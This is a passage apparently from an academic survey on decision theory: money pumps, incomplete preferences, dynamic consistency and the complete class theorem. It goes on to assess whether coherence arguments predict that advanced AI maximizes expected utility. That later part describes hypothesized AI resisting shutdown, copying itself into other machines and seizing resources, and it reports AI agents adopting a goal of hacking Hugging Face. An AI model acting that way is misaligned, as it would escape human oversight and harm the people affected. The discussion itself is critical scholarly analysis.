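The naive agent follows a dominated strategy, because it could have taken the red contract from the start. The sophisticated agent avoids this, but it would pay $10 to give up the right to switch and then take the black contract, since this guarantees an expected payment of about $57. It would then be $10 worse off in every state than if it had taken the black contract and simply not switched.

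The resolute agent loses nothing, but if the ball isn't yellow, it must keep a contract when it would strictly prefer to pay for the other one. Elga says that, unless the agent minds breaking plans, a rule against breaking them is no more plausible than a rule against breaking mirrors. This objection seems stronger here than in Sally's case. Sally has no preference between accepting and refusing B, so her plan never makes her act against a preference.

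Economists have also looked for restrictions on the set of priors that would prevent such reversals. The usual restriction, rectangularity, requires the set to include every way of combining the agent's probabilities for what it will learn with its probabilities for what is true given what it learns. In the urn, the probability of yellow ranges from 0 to 2/3, and the probability of red if the ball is not yellow ranges from 1/3 to 1. If any value in one range can be combined with any value in the other, the probability of red can be anywhere from 1/9 to 1. With this larger set, the lowest expected payment from the black contract is $0 at the start, so the agent takes the red contract and never wants to switch. But it now ignores the fact that exactly a third of the balls are red, and it no longer makes both of Ellsberg's typical choices. It would also need a different set if it were going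 to learn whether the ball was black.

Incomplete preferences avoid the reversal more easily. Nehring points out that updating each prior separately causes no inconsistency under the unanimity rule. Suppose two plans differ only if some event happens. Under each prior, the difference between their expected utilities beforehand is the probability of the event multiplied by the difference after updating on the event. So if the event has positive probability under every prior, a plan is better under every prior beforehand exactly when it is better under every prior afterwards. In the urn example, the agent has no preference between the contracts at the start and none after learning that the ball is not yellow.

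### Planning under complete ignorance

Giang (2012), in *Dynamic consistency and decision making under vacuous belief*, asks which rules for complete ignorance let an agent solve a problem in stages. The agent replaces each later part of the problem with a guaranteed utility it considers equally good, then evaluates what remains. Sequential consistency requires this method always to give the same result as evaluating the whole act at once. Expected utility satisfies this requirement, which is why people can break a large decision into smaller ones. Giang assumes that when an agent in complete ignorance learns something, it remains ignorant about the possibilities that are left.

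The Hurwicz rule with α = 0.5 fails this test. It values the act (0, 0, 1) at 0.5. Suppose the agent will first learn whether the first state is true. The act is worth 0 if it is, and 0.5 if it isn't, because the remaining outcomes are 0 and 1. Applying the rule again to 0 and 0.5 gives 0.25. The agent would therefore choose the act over a certain 0.4 if it evaluates the act all at once, but choose the 0.4 if it evaluates the act in stages.

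Giang proves a general result for complete and transitive rankings of acts with utilities from 0 to 1. He assumes that only the best and worst outcomes matter, that improving them never makes an act worse, and that small changes in outcomes never cause a jump in value. A rule of this kind is sequentially consistent if and only if there is a number a such that:

- an act is worth its worst outcome if all its outcomes are at least a;
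- an act is worth its best outcome if all its outcomes are at most a;
- any other act is worth a.

Giang interprets a as the amount the agent would accept in exchange for an act that might yield either 0 or 1, so a lower a means more aversion to uncertainty. Setting a to 0 gives maximin, and setting it to 1 gives maximax. The Hurwicz rule fails for every α strictly between 0 and 1.

Intermediate values of a can make two acts equally good even when one is better in every state. If a = 0.3, for example, then (0.2, 0.4) and (0.25, 1) are both worth 0.3, although the second act is better in both states. So anyone who also accepts dominance in every state must choose maximin or maximax.

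This theorem doesn't cover the protective criterion, because the criterion doesn't give acts numerical values. But the criterion ignores states in which two plans have the same outcome, so learning that none of those states is true can't change how it ranks the plans. The greater threat to the criterion is trades between acts that it leaves tied.

### Money pumps

The best-known money pump exploits a cycle of strict preferences. *Money-Pump Arguments* opens with a story set in 1955, in which a candidate has an offer of a full professorship and the dean has contracts for two other posts. The candidate prefers a full professorship at $5,000 to an associate professorship at $5,500, the associate professorship to an assistant professorship at $6,000, and the assistant professorship to the full one. The dean charges $20 for each exchange, and the candidate trades the full professorship for the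 assistant one, that for the associate one, and that for the full one. After these three exchanges, the candidate has the original contract back and is $60 poorer.

A candidate who knew the dean's intentions could avoid this. The candidate would see that the second exchange would lead to the third, and so back to the full professorship at a loss. The candidate prefers the assistant professorship to that outcome, so would stop after the first exchange. Gustafsson agrees that foresight defeats this version and that a good money-pump argument must assume the agent knows the whole set-up in advance. He claims that other versions work even against agents with foresight.

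All these versions need a cycle of strict preferences. Mongin notes in *The Extended Money Pump Argument* (2012) that they do not apply to other kinds of intransitivity, and regards a 2010 paper by Gustafsson as the most interesting attempt to close this gap. Gustafsson's paper replaces the options with lotteries and applies a dominance principle to them. For example, suppose the acts are A = (2, 1, 1), B = (1, 2, 2) and C = (2, 2, 1), where A ~ B and B ~ C but C ≻ A, and a fair three-sided die decides which act the agent gets.

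| | Die shows 1 | Die shows 2 | Die shows 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lottery 1 | A | B | C |
| Lottery 2 | B | C | A |
| Lottery 3 | C | A | B |

Lottery 1 is as good as lottery 2 if the die shows 1 or 2, since A ~ B and B ~ C, and better if it shows 3, since C ≻ A. By dominance, the agent should prefer lottery 1 to lottery 2. By the same reasoning, it should prefer lottery 2 to lottery 3 and lottery 3 to lottery 1, so its strict preferences form a cycle.

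However, all three lotteries give the same chance of each act. An agent that cares only about which act it gets has no reason to prefer one lottery to another, so the dominance principle looks like the mistake. The principle assumes that two tied acts are equally good, so it doesn't apply if the ties are gaps. The protective criterion also avoids the cycle if the agent applies it directly to the final outcomes. Any two of the lotteries differ in some cases where the first yields 1 and the second 2, and in others where the reverse is true, so the criterion leaves them tied.

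In 1997 the philosopher Ruth Chang suggested a simpler pump, which applies to gaps in an agent's preferences. Suppose the agent can't rank a place in an orchestra against a law career, whether the law career pays $90,500 or $90,000. It starts with the better-paid law job and can trade it for the orchestra place. If it does, it can then trade the orchestra place for the law job at $90,000. It has no preference against either trade, so it may make both and end up $500 worse off than when it started.

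The same pump works against intransitive indifference. An agent that uses the protective criterion starts with C, swaps it for B, and then swaps B for A. It is indifferent at each step but ends up with an act that is worse than C in one state and no better in the others.

In both pumps, the agent can refuse either exchange without acting against its preferences. If it tosses a fair coin whenever it has no preference, it will end up with the worse option a quarter of the time. A trader could offer a small bonus to make the agent strictly prefer each exchange, but if strict preference is transitive, the agent would then prefer what it ends up with to what it had at the start. A pump against an agent with transitive strict preferences must therefore include at least one exchange that the agent is free to refuse.

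### A policy for avoiding the pumps

The philosopher Elliott Thornley has proposed a policy that protects agents with incomplete preferences. An agent following it never chooses an option if it strictly prefers one it has already turned down. Under this policy, an agent that has given up law at $90,500 for the orchestra cannot then take law at $90,000, so it keeps the orchestra. An agent that has swapped C for B cannot then take A.

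Thornley argues that this policy never requires an agent to act against its preferences. His proof assumes that strict preference is transitive, that the agent knows in advance which trades it will face, and that it can predict its later choices. Suppose the agent can take X now, or turn it down and choose between Y and Z later.

1. If the agent strictly preferred X to both Y and Z, it would take X. So if it turns X down, at least one of Y and Z is not worse than X.
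2. Suppose the policy then made it act against a preference. This would mean, for example, that the policy forbade Y because X ≻ Y, but the agent strictly preferred Y to Z.
3. By transitivity, X ≻ Z. Both Y and Z would then be worse than X, which contradicts step 1.

The argument extends to longer sequences. At the start, the agent can pick a final option that is unbeaten, meaning that it strictly prefers no other available option, and then make the choices that lead to it. Such an option always exists if there are finitely many options and strict preference is transitive. At each later choice, the option is still available and still unbeaten, so the agent never turns down anything it strictly prefers.

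The transitivity assumption is essential. Suppose the agent strictly prefers X to Y and Y to Z but has a gap between X and Z. It might turn down X intending to choose Z. The policy then forbids Y, so the agent must choose Z even though it strictly prefers Y. The agent also needs to know what trades are coming. If it gives up the better-paid law job and the orchestra unexpectedly withdraws its offer, the only remaining option may be the law job at $90,000, which the policy forbids. The agent would then lose out because it lacked information, not because of its preferences.

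The policy also handles Elga's bets. By refusing A, the agent turns down the chance to accept both bets, which it strictly prefers to having neither. It may therefore not refuse B as well. (Following such a policy over many choices might gradually remove the effects of an agent's gaps, which matters to anyone who wants to build an agent that keeps them.)

Gustafsson argues in *Money-Pump Arguments* that agents can't escape the pumps by being resolute, because the approach has problems that become apparent when it is spelled out in detail. Sally's case suggests one of them. The agent choosing between the orchestra and law at $90,000 has no preference between them, and the better-paid law job is gone. If rational choice depends only on the options that remain, the agent may take either. It could then rationally make both exchanges and knowingly end up with less than it could have kept.

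This is a reasonable case for a requirement of rationality, but it assumes that only the remaining options matter, and Thornley's policy drops that assumption. Dropping it seems less objectionable for an agent with preference gaps than for the resolute agent in the urn example, because the first agent's past choices settle only what its preferences leave open. An agent that knows it may face such exchanges also has good reason to adopt the policy beforehand.

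The dispute over completeness affects the other axioms too. Gustafsson's money pump for completeness doesn't rely on the other axioms, but his pump for transitivity assumes completeness, his pump for independence assumes completeness and transitivity, and his argument for continuity assumes all three. If the pump for completeness fails, an agent with incomplete preferences can also resist the other three arguments. A maxmin agent can't use this defence, because its preferences are complete and transitive, so it has to answer the pump for independence directly.

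### The complete class theorem

Wald's complete class theorem is explicitly about dominance, unlike the representation theorems of Savage and of von Neumann and Morgenstern. Suppose there are finitely many states and acts, and the agent can randomize between the acts with any probabilities. Then a choice is undominated if and only if it maximizes expected utility for some prior that gives every state a positive probability. An agent that avoids dominated choices therefore looks like an expected-utility maximizer in every menu it faces.

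But the agent need not look like the same expected utility maximizer each time. Suppose a maximin agent must choose between the acts (1, 0) and (0, 1), and can randomize. If it picks the first act with probability x, its expected utilities in the two states are x and 1 − x. The lower of these is greatest at x = 1/2, so it tosses a fair coin, which gives it an expected utility of 1/2 in both states. This choice maximizes expected utility only if the first state has probability 1/2, because at any other probability one of the acts would be better than the toss.

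Now let the menu contain (3, 0) and (0, 1). If the agent picks (3, 0) with probability x, its expected utility is 3x in the first state and 1 − x in the second. These are equal at x = 1/4, where the agent has an expected utility of 3/4 in both states. For this choice to maximize expected utility, the two acts must be equally good, so the probability p of the first state must satisfy 3p = 1 − p, which gives p = 1/4.

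No single prior explains both choices. With p = 1/2, the agent should have taken (3, 0) outright, for an expected utility of 1.5 against 0.5 for the other act. Only the payoffs have changed, and the agent has no new evidence about the states. Expected utility theory requires the probabilities to stay the same across menus, so the theorem supports only a much weaker conclusion. The theorem also takes each act's utility in each state as given, so it assumes that the agent can already rank the outcomes completely.

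Nehring makes a similar point about agents that must announce probabilities. Under a proper scoring rule, an agent with a precise prior expects to do best by announcing its true probabilities. Nehring argues that a completely ignorant agent will assign equal probabilities to the possibilities on any list it is given. In the cydophines example, it would announce one half or one quarter, depending on the list. Each answer maximizes expected utility under some prior, but that prior changes with the list.

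A shifting prior can still leave the agent worse off if it faces several menus. Suppose the maximin agent will choose from both of the menus above, and its payoffs will be added together. If it considers each menu separately, it gets 1/2 + 3/4 = 1.25 in both states. If it instead takes (0, 1) from the first menu and tosses a fair coin for the second, it gets 0 + 1.5 in the first state and 1 + 0.5 in the second, which is 1.5 in both. Its separate choices, taken together, are therefore dominated. The agent can avoid this by applying maximin to both menus as a single problem. By the complete class theorem, its whole plan then maximizes expected payoff under one prior (here 1/4), but a different pair of menus might require a different prior.

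### Choices the agent never faces

Most axioms of choice compare what an agent would do in different situations, many of which will never occur. Manski (2008), in *Partial Prescriptions For Decisions With Partial Knowledge*, doubts that an agent has any reason to care about being consistent across them. He proposes a principle, Respect for Actuality, that advice should help the agent do well in the choice it actually faces. For an agent in complete ignorance, he thinks the only advice that everyone should accept is not to choose a dominated act. If the agent knows some probabilities, it should in his view also respect stochastic dominance. He permits expected utility maximization but gives it no special status.

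Manski finds that even transitivity has a clear justification only when the acts are ordered by dominance. His example is a farmer who doesn't know whether conditions will favour corn or soy. The profit per field is as follows.

| | Conditions favour corn | Conditions favour soy |
|---|---|---|
| Corn | 2 | −1 |
| Soy | −1 | 2 |
| Fallow | 0 | 0 |

The farmer has three fields. One can hold corn or soy, another can hold soy or lie fallow, and the third can hold corn or lie fallow. Choosing corn over soy, soy over fallow, and fallow over corn forms a cycle, but it gives the farmer one field of each kind and a guaranteed total profit of 1. The opposite cycle does the same. Each of the six transitive plans yields 0 or less in one of the two states, so maximin recommends the cycles, as does minimax regret.

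A defender of transitivity can reply that the farmer's preferences aren't cyclic. The farmer cares about total profit, and a maximin ranking of the eight plans by total profit is transitive. The cycle appears only if we treat the choice for each field as revealing a separate preference between crops.

Manski also considers a farmer who can plant only one of the fields and must commit to a choice for each before learning which one it will be. People make such commitments whenever they program an industrial robot or an automated trading system. None of the farmer's eight plans dominates another, so dominance does not rule out the cyclic ones.

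Manski isn't persuaded by the money pump argument either. He argues that someone who repeatedly pays to exchange an apple for an orange, the orange for a fig and the fig for the apple must have forgotten her earlier trades and failed to think about later ones. If she knows the trades are coming, she should treat them as one decision.

Manski is right that inconsistency between choices is not a loss in itself, but his principle can justify more consistency than his examples suggest. He accepts that an agent should consider future choices if its welfare depends on the whole sequence. The maximin agent with two menus loses 0.25 if it faces both and treats them separately. If a fair coin will decide which menu it faces, the same policy gives it an expected utility of 0.625 in each state, when another policy would give it 0.75. It therefore has a reason to coordinate the two choices even though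 it will make only one of them. If it has no idea which menu it will face, no other plan is at least as good in every case and better in some, so its policy is not dominated even though its prior shifts between menus.

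## Do coherence arguments predict what advanced AI will prefer?

Gustafsson uses money pumps to argue that rationality requires an agent to satisfy the axioms of expected utility theory. Some AI safety researchers use similar reasoning to predict what advanced AI systems will be like. Either claim could be true without the other. Developers might build expected utility maximizers even if Gustafsson's conclusion is false, and advanced systems might not be fully rational.

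### The argument and its history

The argument has two premises:

- An agent that we cannot represent as maximizing expected utility will follow, or risks following, dominated strategies.
- Sufficiently advanced AI agents will avoid dominated strategies.

The conclusion of coherence arguments is that we will be able to represent advanced AI agents as maximizing expected utility. People who use these arguments usually add that the agents will pursue goals, acquire resources and resist attempts to switch them off.

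Omohundro (2007), in *The Nature of Self-Improving Artificial Intelligence*, was probably the first to argue this way. He claimed that self-improvement makes systems converge to an architecture based on von Neumann's work in microeconomics. In a talk (Self-Aware Systems, 2007), he said this happens whether a system starts out as a neural network, an evolutionary algorithm or a theorem prover. As it improves itself, it will try to remove vulnerabilities that could cause it a loss or even death, and so become a rational economic agent. He said we could then predict its behavior by finding the action that most increases its expected utility. Omohundro (2008) applied the idea to a chess-playing robot. He argued that unless its designers were very careful, the robot would resist being turned off, try to break into other machines to copy itself, and try to acquire resources without regard for anyone's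 safety.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI researcher known for his warnings about advanced AI, did much to spread the argument. He begins Arbital's *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities* by asking why an artificial intelligence would care that expected utility theory is popular among academics. He answers that a family of theorems supports the theory, each showing that an agent which avoids some kind of self-defeating behaviour must be consistent in some corresponding way. He thinks no rival theory has comparable support.

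### Are there any coherence theorems?

Coherence arguments depend on the claim that agents risk pursuing dominated strategies unless we can represent them as maximizing expected utility. In 2023, Thornley reviewed the results people usually cite for this claim and argued that no theorem establishes it.

| Result | What it establishes | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Representation theorems of von Neumann and Morgenstern, Savage, and Bolker and Jeffrey | Preferences that satisfy certain axioms fit an expected utility formula | Any reference to dominated strategies |
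| Dutch book arguments | A bookmaker can profit for certain from an agent whose degrees of belief violate the laws of probability | Any constraint on preferences |
| Cox's theorem | Degrees of belief that satisfy certain conditions behave like probabilities | Any constraint on preferences, and any reference to dominated strategies |
| Complete class theorem | Undominated choices maximize expected utility for some prior | A reason to have complete and transitive preferences, which the theorem assumes |

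Omohundro claimed to derive expected utility from a lack of vulnerabilities instead of from axioms. Thornley objects that Omohundro overlooked completeness and continuity, and that he treated preferences without cycles as if they were transitive. For example, the coffee drinker who cares only about taste has no cycle of strict preferences, but her indifference is intransitive, so no utility function represents her preferences.

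Many replies to Thornley were about his terminology. Several commenters use "coherence theorem" for any result that links avoiding some self-defeating behaviour to some kind of consistency, and such results exist. Thornley answered that people may use the term as they like, but that the argument about AI works only with a theorem that establishes expected utility maximization.

One commenter offered a simple theorem of the looser kind. Suppose an agent has a price for switching from any situation to any other, with a negative price meaning that it demands payment. If nobody can profit by leading the agent round a loop of switches, its prices around any loop must sum to zero or less. For example, if it would pay 2 to move from X to Y and 3 to move from Y to Z, it must demand at least 5 to move from Z back to X. Thornley accepted the theorem but pointed out that it rules out only cycles. It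 does not even require the agent to have a single exchange rate between two situations. An agent that demands 1 to switch from X to Y and 1 to switch back satisfies the condition. This resembles Bewley's agent, which buys and sells the same bet at different prices.

Yudkowsky replied that money pumps supply the missing axioms and that the complete class theorem then completes the argument. He argued that an agent with no preference between two goods would have no reason to refuse a swap that helped complete a pump. Thornley answered that an agent would have such a reason if it followed his policy of never choosing an option worse than one it had already turned down.

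Yudkowsky also asked for an example of something powerful that steers the future and avoids dominated strategies but doesn't look like an expected utility maximizer. Thornley's example is an agent, as powerful as you like, that strictly prefers A to A− but has gaps between B and each of them. This shows that such an agent is possible if it follows his policy, but not whether anyone would build one or whether its gaps would survive training.

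Another commenter found that the policy can give the wrong result when chance is involved. Suppose an agent turns down a sure 5 for a coin toss that yields 12 on heads and a choice between 1 and 2 on tails. If the coin lands tails, both options are worse than the 5, so the policy, read literally, forbids both. The natural fix is to apply the policy to whole plans, judged by their expected utility at the start. Tossing the coin and taking 2 on tails has an expected utility of 7, which is more than 5, so the agent may carry out that plan.

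Some commenters argued that an agent following the policy would gradually come to resemble an expected utility maximizer. Once it has given up law at $90,500 for the orchestra, it acts as if the orchestra were at least as good as law at that salary, and enough choices of this kind might fill all the gaps in its preferences. The prediction would then be nearly right in the long run. But the agent's apparent utility function would depend on arbitrary early choices, so the prediction would not help anyone foresee what the agent would do.

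The two sides also start from different expectations about whether preferences will be complete. If gaps are allowed, there are 355 transitive ways to rank four options, and only 75 of them are complete, which favours expecting gaps. But a utility function might be simpler to produce than an arbitrary pattern of gaps. Neither consideration seems strong, because training doesn't pick preferences at random and it is unclear how much it favours this kind of simplicity.

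### Will advanced AI avoid exploitation?

The philosopher Adam Bales examines the argument in more detail, including the premise that advanced AI will avoid dominated strategies. He calls an agent exploitable if someone could offer it a series of trades that guarantees it a loss.

Bales first notes that an unexploitable agent might still violate continuity. Suppose an agent prefers A to B and B to C, but would always take B over a gamble between A and C, however small the risk of C. Let A− be A minus a penny, and suppose the agent still prefers it to B. The agent then prefers A− to every such gamble, so it would pay a penny to remove a 10% risk of C, and also to remove a risk of one in a billion. The agent gets something for its penny, so the loss isn't guaranteed, though the preference may seem strange. Bales suggests that an AI designed to promote wellbeing might treat the suffering of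 infinitely many people as an outcome like C. Researchers could use a model that omits continuity, or assume continuity for simplicity.

The case for expecting AI to avoid exploitation is that much effort will go into making it capable. Developers will work on this directly, they and the market will discard less capable systems, and AI will help improve its successors. If exploitable preferences make a system less capable, this effort should reduce them.

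Bales doubts that competitive pressure would eliminate inconsistent preferences. Company boards face strong competition, but many decide by majority vote, which can produce cyclic preferences. Suppose Alice ranks three plans Z, X, Y from best to worst, Bob ranks them X, Y, Z, and Carol ranks them Y, Z, X. Then a majority prefers X to Y, Y to Z, and Z to X. Companies with such boards survive, perhaps because they seldom face the full series of votes needed to exploit the cycle. A board can also avoid cycling by refusing to reopen settled questions. Bales adds that many animals satisfy the axioms more closely than people do, so greater intelligence may not bring greater consistency. Preferences that respond to more features of the world may be harder to keep consistent.

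The benefits of being unexploitable may also be small. An exploiter would have to know the AI's preferences, want to take advantage of them and be able to offer the relevant trades. Someone who could do all this could often cheat the AI in other ways, for example by lying to it or knowing more about the stock market. As Harris points out in a summary of Bales's paper, a system that always avoids exploitation will also spend resources on situations that are unlikely to arise.

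Those resources could be large. Thirty independent yes-or-no questions generate more than a billion states, and exact expected utility calculations quickly become infeasible as more questions are added. A system can use a coarser list of states, but it then ignores distinctions that may matter.

Bales describes a further problem when an AI designs its own successor. Suppose the AI prefers A to B, B to C and C to A. To make the successor's preferences transitive, the AI must remove or reverse at least one of these preferences. If the successor prefers A to C, it will sometimes pay to exchange C for A, even though the original AI prefers C. Removing the cycle is therefore not clearly an improvement by the original AI's own preferences.

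Bales concludes that the disadvantages of complete immunity probably outweigh the benefits. He still expects some pressure towards maximizing expected utility, mostly in situations that an AI is likely to meet and where exploitation is a real danger. An approximate version of the complete class theorem fits this weaker conclusion. If an agent can randomize, and no available plan beats its own by more than ε in every state, then under some prior its plan falls short of the best available expected utility by at most ε. For example, suppose the agent can randomize between (1, 0) and (0, 1) but settles for 0.45 in both states. Choosing by a fair coin toss would have given it an expected 0.05 more in each state. If the states are equally probable, its plan also falls 0.05 short of the best expected utility. But as in the exact theorem, the prior can be different for every menu.

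### Coherence as a pressure

Grace (2021), in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, also says that AI may be pushed towards coherence without necessarily reaching it. She thinks coherence arguments describe incentives, which could work through an AI reforming its own preferences, through the people or selection processes that produce it, or through competition with more coherent systems.

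Her example is an assistant that buys its user a gym membership for $5 a week. It upgrades to a $7 membership that adds morning classes, then accepts a $1 discount for using the gym only in the evenings. The user now pays $6 for roughly what $5 would have bought. If the assistant wants its user to have money, it and its makers have a reason to change how it makes these choices.

An agent with a reason to become coherent may not act on it. AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* (2021), written primarily by Grace, lists conditions for an agent to make itself coherent without outside help. The agent must be able to detect the inconsistency, face a realistic chance of loss large enough to make the problem a priority, be motivated by the prospect of loss to become coherent, and be able to alter its own preferences. Even losing money might not motivate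 it to change, because it might conclude that a series of trades, each of which it liked, must have been good overall.

Grace admits that nobody knows how strong these pressures are. People still make the choices in Allais's case after hundreds of thousands of years of biological and cultural evolution. She warns against reading much into this, since computers have quickly acquired abilities that evolution took far longer to produce.

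She also guesses that reform would leave an agent's preferences much as they were, but less conflicted. In her example, an agent that is indifferent to trading anywhere from ten to fifteen blue balls for a red one would probably settle on about twelve. This is less convincing than the gym membership example. If the agent would buy red balls for fifteen blue balls and sell them for ten, others can exploit it. But if it buys only below ten and sells only above fifteen, like Bewley's agent, nobody can exploit it this way, so the threat of exploitation gives it no reason to choose a single exchange rate.

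Levine was still making the argument from selection in September 2026. Besides competition, he points to reinforcement learning, the main method of training AI agents, which scores actions with a numerical reward and so encodes an objective explicitly. But he also notes that trained agents often fail to adopt the reward as their own goal, especially in conditions that differ from those in training. Using a complete ranking in training therefore does not guarantee that the agent will have one.

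Training might nevertheless favour expected utility, independently of money pumps, if developers score a system by its average reward. Suppose they train it on many problems in which it must choose between the acts (8, 2) and (1, 7) without knowing the state. If the first state is true in 45% of the problems, always choosing (8, 2) earns 4.7 on average and always choosing (1, 7) earns 4.3. A well-trained system will then act, on problems like these, as if the first state had a probability of 0.45. If the developers instead scored it by its worst average across several sets of problems, they would select for something closer to maxmin expected utility.

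Competition does not always favour coherent agents either. Suppose an agent's utility is proportional to its wealth, and it can repeatedly bet any part of that wealth, with a 60% chance of doubling the stake and a 40% chance of losing it. Betting everything each time maximizes its expected utility and violates no axiom, but it leaves the agent with only a 0.6% chance of having anything after ten rounds. A rival that bets a fifth of its wealth each time will typically increase it by about 2% per round, so it will almost certainly outlast the first agent.

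### When future trades are unknown

Money-pump arguments assume that the agent knows which trades it will face. Thornley's defence of gaps assumes this too, and some critics regard the assumption as its weakness because real agents seldom know what offers are coming. One critic suggested that an agent would do better to treat its gaps as indifference, since it would then need no foresight.

But an agent can have incomplete preferences and still avoid ending up with something worse than it had. If it follows Bewley's principle of inertia, it trades only when it strictly prefers what it would get, which protects it even if it foresees none of the offers. The drawback is that it will also turn down trades it has no objection to.

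An agent with complete preferences can also lose out because it doesn't know what trades it will be offered later. Suppose it prefers Y to X and Z to Y. It trades X for Y, then meets someone who would have given it Z for X but doesn't want Y. It is left with Y when it could have had Z, although nothing is wrong with its preferences.

Unexpected offers are a bigger problem for a maxmin agent. In the example with Ellsberg's urn, it could avoid paying $10 to switch contracts by looking ahead, but only if it expects the offer to switch. An expected utility maximizer doesn't need to look ahead. If it takes the black contract because it thinks black is more likely than red, learning that the ball isn't yellow raises both probabilities in the same proportion, so it still prefers the black contract. Ignorance about future trades therefore strengthens the case against maxmin but does little to support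 completeness.

### When the list of states is incomplete

Coherence arguments also assume a full list of states, because whether a strategy is dominated depends on which states are listed. An agent with coherent preferences can follow a dominated strategy if its list is too short. Suppose it believes that only three horses are running, with probabilities of winning of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. It is willing to pay 5, 3 and 2 for bets that each return 10 if the horse wins. A bookmaker who knows about a fourth horse sells it all three bets. The agent breaks even if one of the three horses wins and loses 10 if the fourth does, so not betting is never worse and is sometimes better.

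An unlisted state can also justify a choice that looked dominated. Refusing both of Elga's bets gives up a certain $5 only if the bookmaker always pays. If the bookmaker might collect $10 on the losing bet and disappear without paying the $15 owed on the winning one, an agent that accepts both could lose $10. So we can't tell whether an AI has followed a dominated strategy without knowing which states it takes into account.

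Savage discussed this problem in *The Foundations of Statistics*. An agent that took his theory to its logical extreme would have to choose a single plan for its whole life, covering every possible state of the world, and he considered this ridiculous. He therefore applied the theory to "small worlds", simplified decision problems that leave out most of what might matter. In his example, a man chooses between a sedan, a convertible and keeping his money. He may treat these as three definite outcomes, although their value depends on his holidays, his family's health and inflation. An outcome in a small world is therefore an act with uncertain results in a larger one.

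Savage also recognized that a small world can satisfy all his axioms and still yield probabilities that differ from those in the larger world. Suppose an agent thinks its boat is equally likely to be sound or unsound. It can bet on either, and the prize is a mooring permit with a utility of 2 if the boat is sound and 1 if it isn't. The bet on a sound boat has an expected utility of 1, and the other bet has an expected utility of 0.5. If we overlook the difference in the permit's value, the agent seems to give soundness a probability of 2/3. If the value of every other prize varies in the same proportion, we can never detect the error from the agent's bets. So even if an AI behaves coherently on one set of problems, the probabilities we infer from its choices may not apply to a wider set.

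An agent that suspects its list of states is incomplete can add one for everything it hasn't thought of, but its choice may then depend on the utilities it assigns to its acts in that state. In the boat example, moving had an expected utility of 0.8 and staying 0.75. Suppose the agent gives the extra state a probability of 5% and assumes that staying ashore would still be worth 0.75 in it. Moving then has an expected utility of 0.76 + 0.05x, where x is the utility of having moved if the extra state is true. The agent should stay if x is below −0.2, which is possible because a utility of 0 stands for storm damage, and a ban on houseboats might be worse. The axioms require the agent to act as if it had a value for x, but they don't determine that value.

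Karni and Vierø proposed a rule, called reverse Bayesianism, under which an agent that discovers a new possibility keeps the probabilities of the old states in the same ratio. If the agent learns that a ban is possible and gives it a probability of 0.1, the probability of no ban and a sound boat becomes 0.72, and the probability of no ban and an unsound boat becomes 0.18, which is still a ratio of four to one. The rule doesn't determine the 0.1, and it isn't always plausible. If the agent first hears of a type of hull rot that surveyors often miss, it should probably become less confident that the boat is sound. Being coherent before the discovery doesn't determine how the agent should revise its probabilities afterward.

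### How much coherence would predict

Even if advanced AI maximizes expected utility, we may be unable to predict its choices without knowing its probabilities. Take the acts (8, 2) and (1, 7) again, and let p be the agent's probability for the first state. The acts have expected utilities of 2 + 6p and 7 − 6p, so the agent prefers the first if p is above 5/12 (about 0.417). An agent with a probability of 0.45 takes (8, 2), and one with a probability of 0.4 takes (1, 7). Both agents are coherent, and under deep uncertainty the evidence may favor neither probability.

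The complete class theorem implies that if an agent can randomize, any undominated choice from a single menu maximizes expected utility under some prior. So if we know an agent's utilities but not its prior, coherence predicts only that it will avoid dominated choices, and an agent with gaps in its preferences can do that too.

Coherence becomes more informative once we have seen the agent choose. If an expected utility maximizer strictly prefers (8, 2) to (1, 7), then its probability p for the first state is above 5/12. It must then prefer (4, 0) to a certain 1, because 4p is greater than 1. A maximin agent also prefers (8, 2) to (1, 7), but it takes the certain 1 over (4, 0). So assuming that the agent maximizes expected utility lets us predict its second choice from its first, provided that we know its utilities and that its prior doesn't change between menus.

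If we know the agent's utilities, we could also find its prior more exactly by raising or lowering the 8 until the agent switches. It switches at about 7.1 if p is 0.45, and at 8.5 if p is 0.4. Levine describes a theorem by Richens and Everitt that generalizes this method. The theorem applies to an agent that does nearly as well as possible in every version of its environment that results from certain changes. In almost all cases the theorem covers, the agent's choices reveal an approximate model of the causes that affect its utility. But the theorem takes the utility function as given. If we know neither the agent's goal nor its picture of the world, many combinations of the two fit the same behaviour.

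### Can any behaviour count as coherent?

The AI safety researcher Rohin Shah raises a more basic objection, that every possible behaviour maximizes some utility function. Grace gives the example of a creature that twitches on the ground. If we assign utility 1 to the exact history in which it makes those twitches and 0 to every other history, the creature counts as a perfect maximizer. Similarly, someone who pays to fly to Paris and then pays to fly home has not been money-pumped if they wanted to visit the city.

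This objection also applies to the premise that advanced AI will avoid dominated strategies. Suppose an agent pays a penny to trade an apple for a banana, another to trade the banana for a carrot, and a third to get the apple back. If it cares only about fruit, vegetables and money, it has followed a dominated strategy. If it enjoys trading, it may have got what it wanted. So if utility may depend on anything, no behaviour counts as dominated, and the premise is as empty as the conclusion that advanced AI will maximize expected utility.

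The usual reply is to restrict what the utility function may depend on. If it may depend only on what the agent finally owns, paying three pennies to end up with the same apple is a loss again. Some researchers consider only resources such as money and energy, or effects far away in space and time, because these matter for the danger an AI might pose. Bales agrees that restrictions can make coherence arguments predictive again, but each restriction needs a justification. The justification might come from how developers train AI, or from a reason to expect simple utility functions. Much of the prediction then comes from knowledge about the AI's goals. According to Levine, hundreds of AI agents took on the goal of hacking the website Hugging Face in July 2026, and the goal came from another AI agent. Knowing that those agents were coherent would not have been enough to predict that goal.

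Grace accepts that coherence rules out no behaviour, but thinks it can still make some behaviour more likely. She compares two couples in parked cars. One couple is happy there, while the other can't agree whether to go to the mountains or the sea. The cars look the same from outside, but the second couple will probably drive off eventually. Similarly, a twitching creature might have conflicting internal preferences that would lead it to change, even though some utility function fits what it has done so far. She doubts that it would resolve the conflict by coming to value its exact sequence of twitches. She thinks it would more likely pursue something close to its earlier aims with less waste, and so look more goal-directed.

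This seems right for systems that have something like preferences inside them, apart from their behaviour. Grace concedes that coherence arguments may not apply to systems without such preferences. With her reply, the argument also loses its original appeal, which was that we could predict what an AI would do without knowing how it works.

### What power-seeking requires beyond coherence

Many people care about coherence because they expect coherent agents to seek power. In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, Tarsney (2025) shows that this conclusion requires several assumptions beyond coherence. He assumes that agents maximize expected utility rather than deriving this from the threat of sure losses, an approach he is sceptical of. To represent ignorance about an agent's goals, he draws its utility function at random from a distribution that treats all outcomes alike, excludes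 no region of possible utilities, and assigns zero probability to complete indifference.

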